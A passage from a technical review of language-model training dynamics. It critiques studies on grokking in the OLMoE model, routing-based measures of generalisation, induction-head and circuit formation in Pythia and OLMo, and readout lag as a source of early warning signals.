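To look for a cause, Aoyama and Wilcox then deleted attention heads one at a time and checked whether removing the specialised ones restored the fit to human reading. They also calculated 200 correlations across different models, checkpoints and datasets. More than half were not significant, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

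They also trained two-layer models with Chen and colleagues' penalty on syntactic attention, or with a similar penalty on copying. The syntactic penalty usually gave a better fit at the end of training. On one dataset, the fit levelled off or kept improving while the ordinary model's fit declined. The copying penalty had mixed effects and worsened the fit on MECO at both penalty strengths. In many cases, the penalties only reduced the decline and did not prevent it.

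These results partly support a causal link, though Aoyama and Wilcox describe them as somewhat inconclusive. The penalties also made the models worse at grammar or at using context. Larger models tend to fit reading times less well than smaller ones, so part of the improved fit might come from weakening the models in general.

### Grokking in a 7-billion-parameter model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report that grokking occurs in OLMoE, a public language model with 7 billion parameters. They also report that two measures of the model's internal routing track generalisation without any test data.

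OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 64 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them, so only about 1 billion parameters process any one token. Li and colleagues used 10 evenly spaced checkpoints from a run of about 5 trillion tokens, or roughly one every 500 billion. OLMoE already had induction heads at its first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so this spacing is far too coarse to detect a transition of that kind.

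#### What counts as memorised

Li and colleagues sampled 10,000 training texts from each of four domains (maths, code, commonsense and chemistry). They counted a text as memorised from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed below a limit and within 0.05 of its value at the final checkpoint. They set the limit separately for each domain so that 20 to 25% of the texts counted as memorised before the end of training.

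The definition can't be applied during a run because it depends on the final loss. It is also lenient. A robustness check on the chemistry domain used limits from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 0.14, which is far too low for it to recite the text.

A bigger problem is that OLMoE sees nearly every text only once, so a text may start to count as memorised before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that earlier work might have called it generalisation. In modular addition, generalisation means a low loss on pairs the network has never seen.

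#### How they find the delay

Li and colleagues measured generalisation with benchmark scores. The raw checkpoints followed instructions badly, so they first lightly fine-tuned each one for three epochs. They counted a test question as learned from the point after which the model almost always answered it correctly.

They then grouped the training texts by the checkpoint at which the model memorised them, and the test questions by the checkpoint at which it learned them. They matched each training group to one test group by the similarity of their text, using numerical representations from a separate language model. In four matched pairs from the maths domain, test accuracy surged after the training loss levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

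Much of this pattern follows from the grouping. If one collects all the questions that the model started to get right at a particular checkpoint, the group's accuracy will jump at that checkpoint, even if accuracy over all questions rises smoothly. The loss of a training group levels off at the expected time for the same reason. The grouping doesn't explain the matching between training groups and question groups, but that matching depends on similar wording, which doesn't show that the training texts helped with the test questions. It also assigns a partner to each group that it matches, however poor the resemblance.

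The comparison with the original grokking result is therefore loose. Power and colleagues measured performance on one arithmetic operation, using two parts of the same table. Li and colleagues compared the loss on web text with scores on a different task after additional training. A delay between those two is unsurprising and could occur without the model switching from memorising to a general algorithm.

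#### Two measures of routing

The routing measures are the more original part of the work. For each text and layer, Li and colleagues rank the experts by router weight and keep the top ones until their weights add up to 70% of the total. The experts kept in each layer, listed in layer order, form the text's pathway. The pathway distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one pathway into the other. If one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in a layer and another uses 3 and 5, that layer adds 1 to the distance.

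The distance was low at first, when all texts took nearly the same route. It rose as the model learned, then fell within each domain after the texts had been classed as memorised. It fell most steeply in the early layers but rose in the last layer. Li and colleagues interpret the fall as the model finding shared ways to process related texts.

Pathway consistency compares neighbouring layers for a single text. The router holds a vector for each expert. Averaging these vectors, weighted by how much the text uses each expert, gives one vector per layer. The measure depends on the angle between the vectors of successive layers. The printed formula gives higher values for more erratic routes, but Li and colleagues interpret higher values as smoother routes in their results, so they must have reversed the sign somewhere.

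These are the correlations with benchmark accuracy:

| Quantity | Maths | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

#### What the correlations are worth

Li and colleagues calculated these correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. They also report rank correlations, whose values are consistent with about four to six checkpoints per domain. With four points, a correlation of 0.95 is only borderline statistically significant, and even that assumes the points are independent, which successive checkpoints of one run are not.

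Li and colleagues chose the stretch where accuracy rises, so any quantity with a steady trend will also correlate strongly with accuracy. The number of training steps would probably correlate about as well as the routing measures, but they don't include that comparison. The training loss correlates poorly over this stretch partly because it was already nearly flat and noisy.

The maths score partly reflects how much a checkpoint can learn from three epochs of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning used a large set of maths problems. Doubling the size of the fine-tuning update barely changed the correlations, but that check covered only the commonsense domain.

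The distance between maths and code texts fluctuated without falling, so the decline isn't a general drift that affects all pairs of texts. It also doesn't seem to come from the router favouring fewer experts, since a measure of how evenly it spread the weight explained only about 6% of the variation in distance.

Li and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. It bounds a model's error using the effective dimension of its routing, which is

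$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\lambda}$$

Here the $\mu_i$ measure how strongly routing and experts together make inputs look alike in different directions, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on changes to the weights. Each direction with a large $\mu_i$ counts as nearly 1 and the rest as nearly 0, so simpler routing lowers the bound on the error. But the theorem covers a one-layer model with a fixed router, while the claim about OLMoE is that changes in routing produce generalisation.

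The measures may still turn out to be good monitors. They take little compute, they use the network's internal activity, and they may well reflect something real about how OLMoE shares its computation. So far, though, the evidence comes from a single run, in which they changed at the same time as accuracy, not before it. It includes no intervention on the routing and no second model. A fairer trial would fix the rule on OLMoE and use it to predict the next checkpoint's score in another mixture-of-experts model.

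### Circuits and features above a billion parameters

Most other studies at this scale establish the order in which things form. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* does this with Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) does it with OLMo-2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, tested on prompts containing labelled examples. From the first checkpoint, both OLMo-2 models could copy a label that recurred in the prompt. They then learned to withhold a label when every label had appeared only once, and finally to find a label by the class of the example.

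The order was the same in both models, but the timing differed. The smaller model learned to withhold labels between 315 and 839 billion tokens, while the larger one mostly did so by 42 billion. A forecast based on the smaller model's timing would have placed this change at least seven times too late in the larger model's training.

Internal changes don't always precede a jump in performance either. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used a crosscoder, a tool that learns one set of features for several checkpoints so that researchers can follow each feature through training. In Pythia, detectors for particular tokens gave way to detectors for general grammatical categories, and this continued after accuracy had levelled off. A measure that responds to any internal reorganisation would therefore give false alarms.

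*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the overall algorithm for a task stayed the same even when the components that carried it out changed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compared the induction heads present when the circuit formed with those in the final model, and found that only about a third of all the heads in either group were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end of training.

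Measures that track the finished network's heads back through training can miss the heads that performed the function at the transition. UAS and the best prefix-matching score avoid this problem because they are computed from the best heads at each checkpoint.

#### Measured lead times

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that its spectral signal, the spread of a head's outputs, precedes specialisation by one or two checkpoints for induction heads but has no lead for previous-token heads. The signal therefore gives no advance notice of previous-token heads, which Howe used as a precursor.

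The longest warning, two to four checkpoints, was for attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, long after induction had formed. In OLMoE, which was trained on the same data, the share rose gradually. The warning was shortest in OLMo, where it would have been most useful because the change was abrupt.

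*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of lead, in which a model represents information before it can express it. A language model's last step multiplies its internal state by an output matrix, the readout, to get the logits, and this matrix also has to be learned. By step 512 of training Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the internal state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between verbs such as "is" and "are" was still at chance.

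They also combined early internal states with later readouts. In Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, applying the readout from step 1,000 to the states from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.5 nats, so the readout had lagged behind the internal states. In Pythia, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. This is close to when Olsson and colleagues found the induction bump in their large models.

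Some published onset dates may therefore mark when the readout caught up. A slow readout probably doesn't explain the copying jump in Pythia, because Howe also found almost no induction attention at step 512, and attention scores don't pass through the readout. But it could explain part of the delay between structure and grammar in BERT, because Chen and colleagues measured UAS from attention and BLiMP from the model's outputs.

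A classifier on a model's internal state can serve as a leading indicator, but its lead over the model's own answers depends on the readout's learning rate. He and colleagues varied only this rate in networks with 31 million parameters. At a quarter of the normal rate, the gap between the classifier and the model's answers closed by step 2,048. At the normal rate and at four times that rate, it closed by step 1,024, and the early gap was smaller with the faster readout. The final losses agreed to within 0.06 nats. The size of the effect in larger models is unknown, because they trained each network only once and the readout made up about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model.
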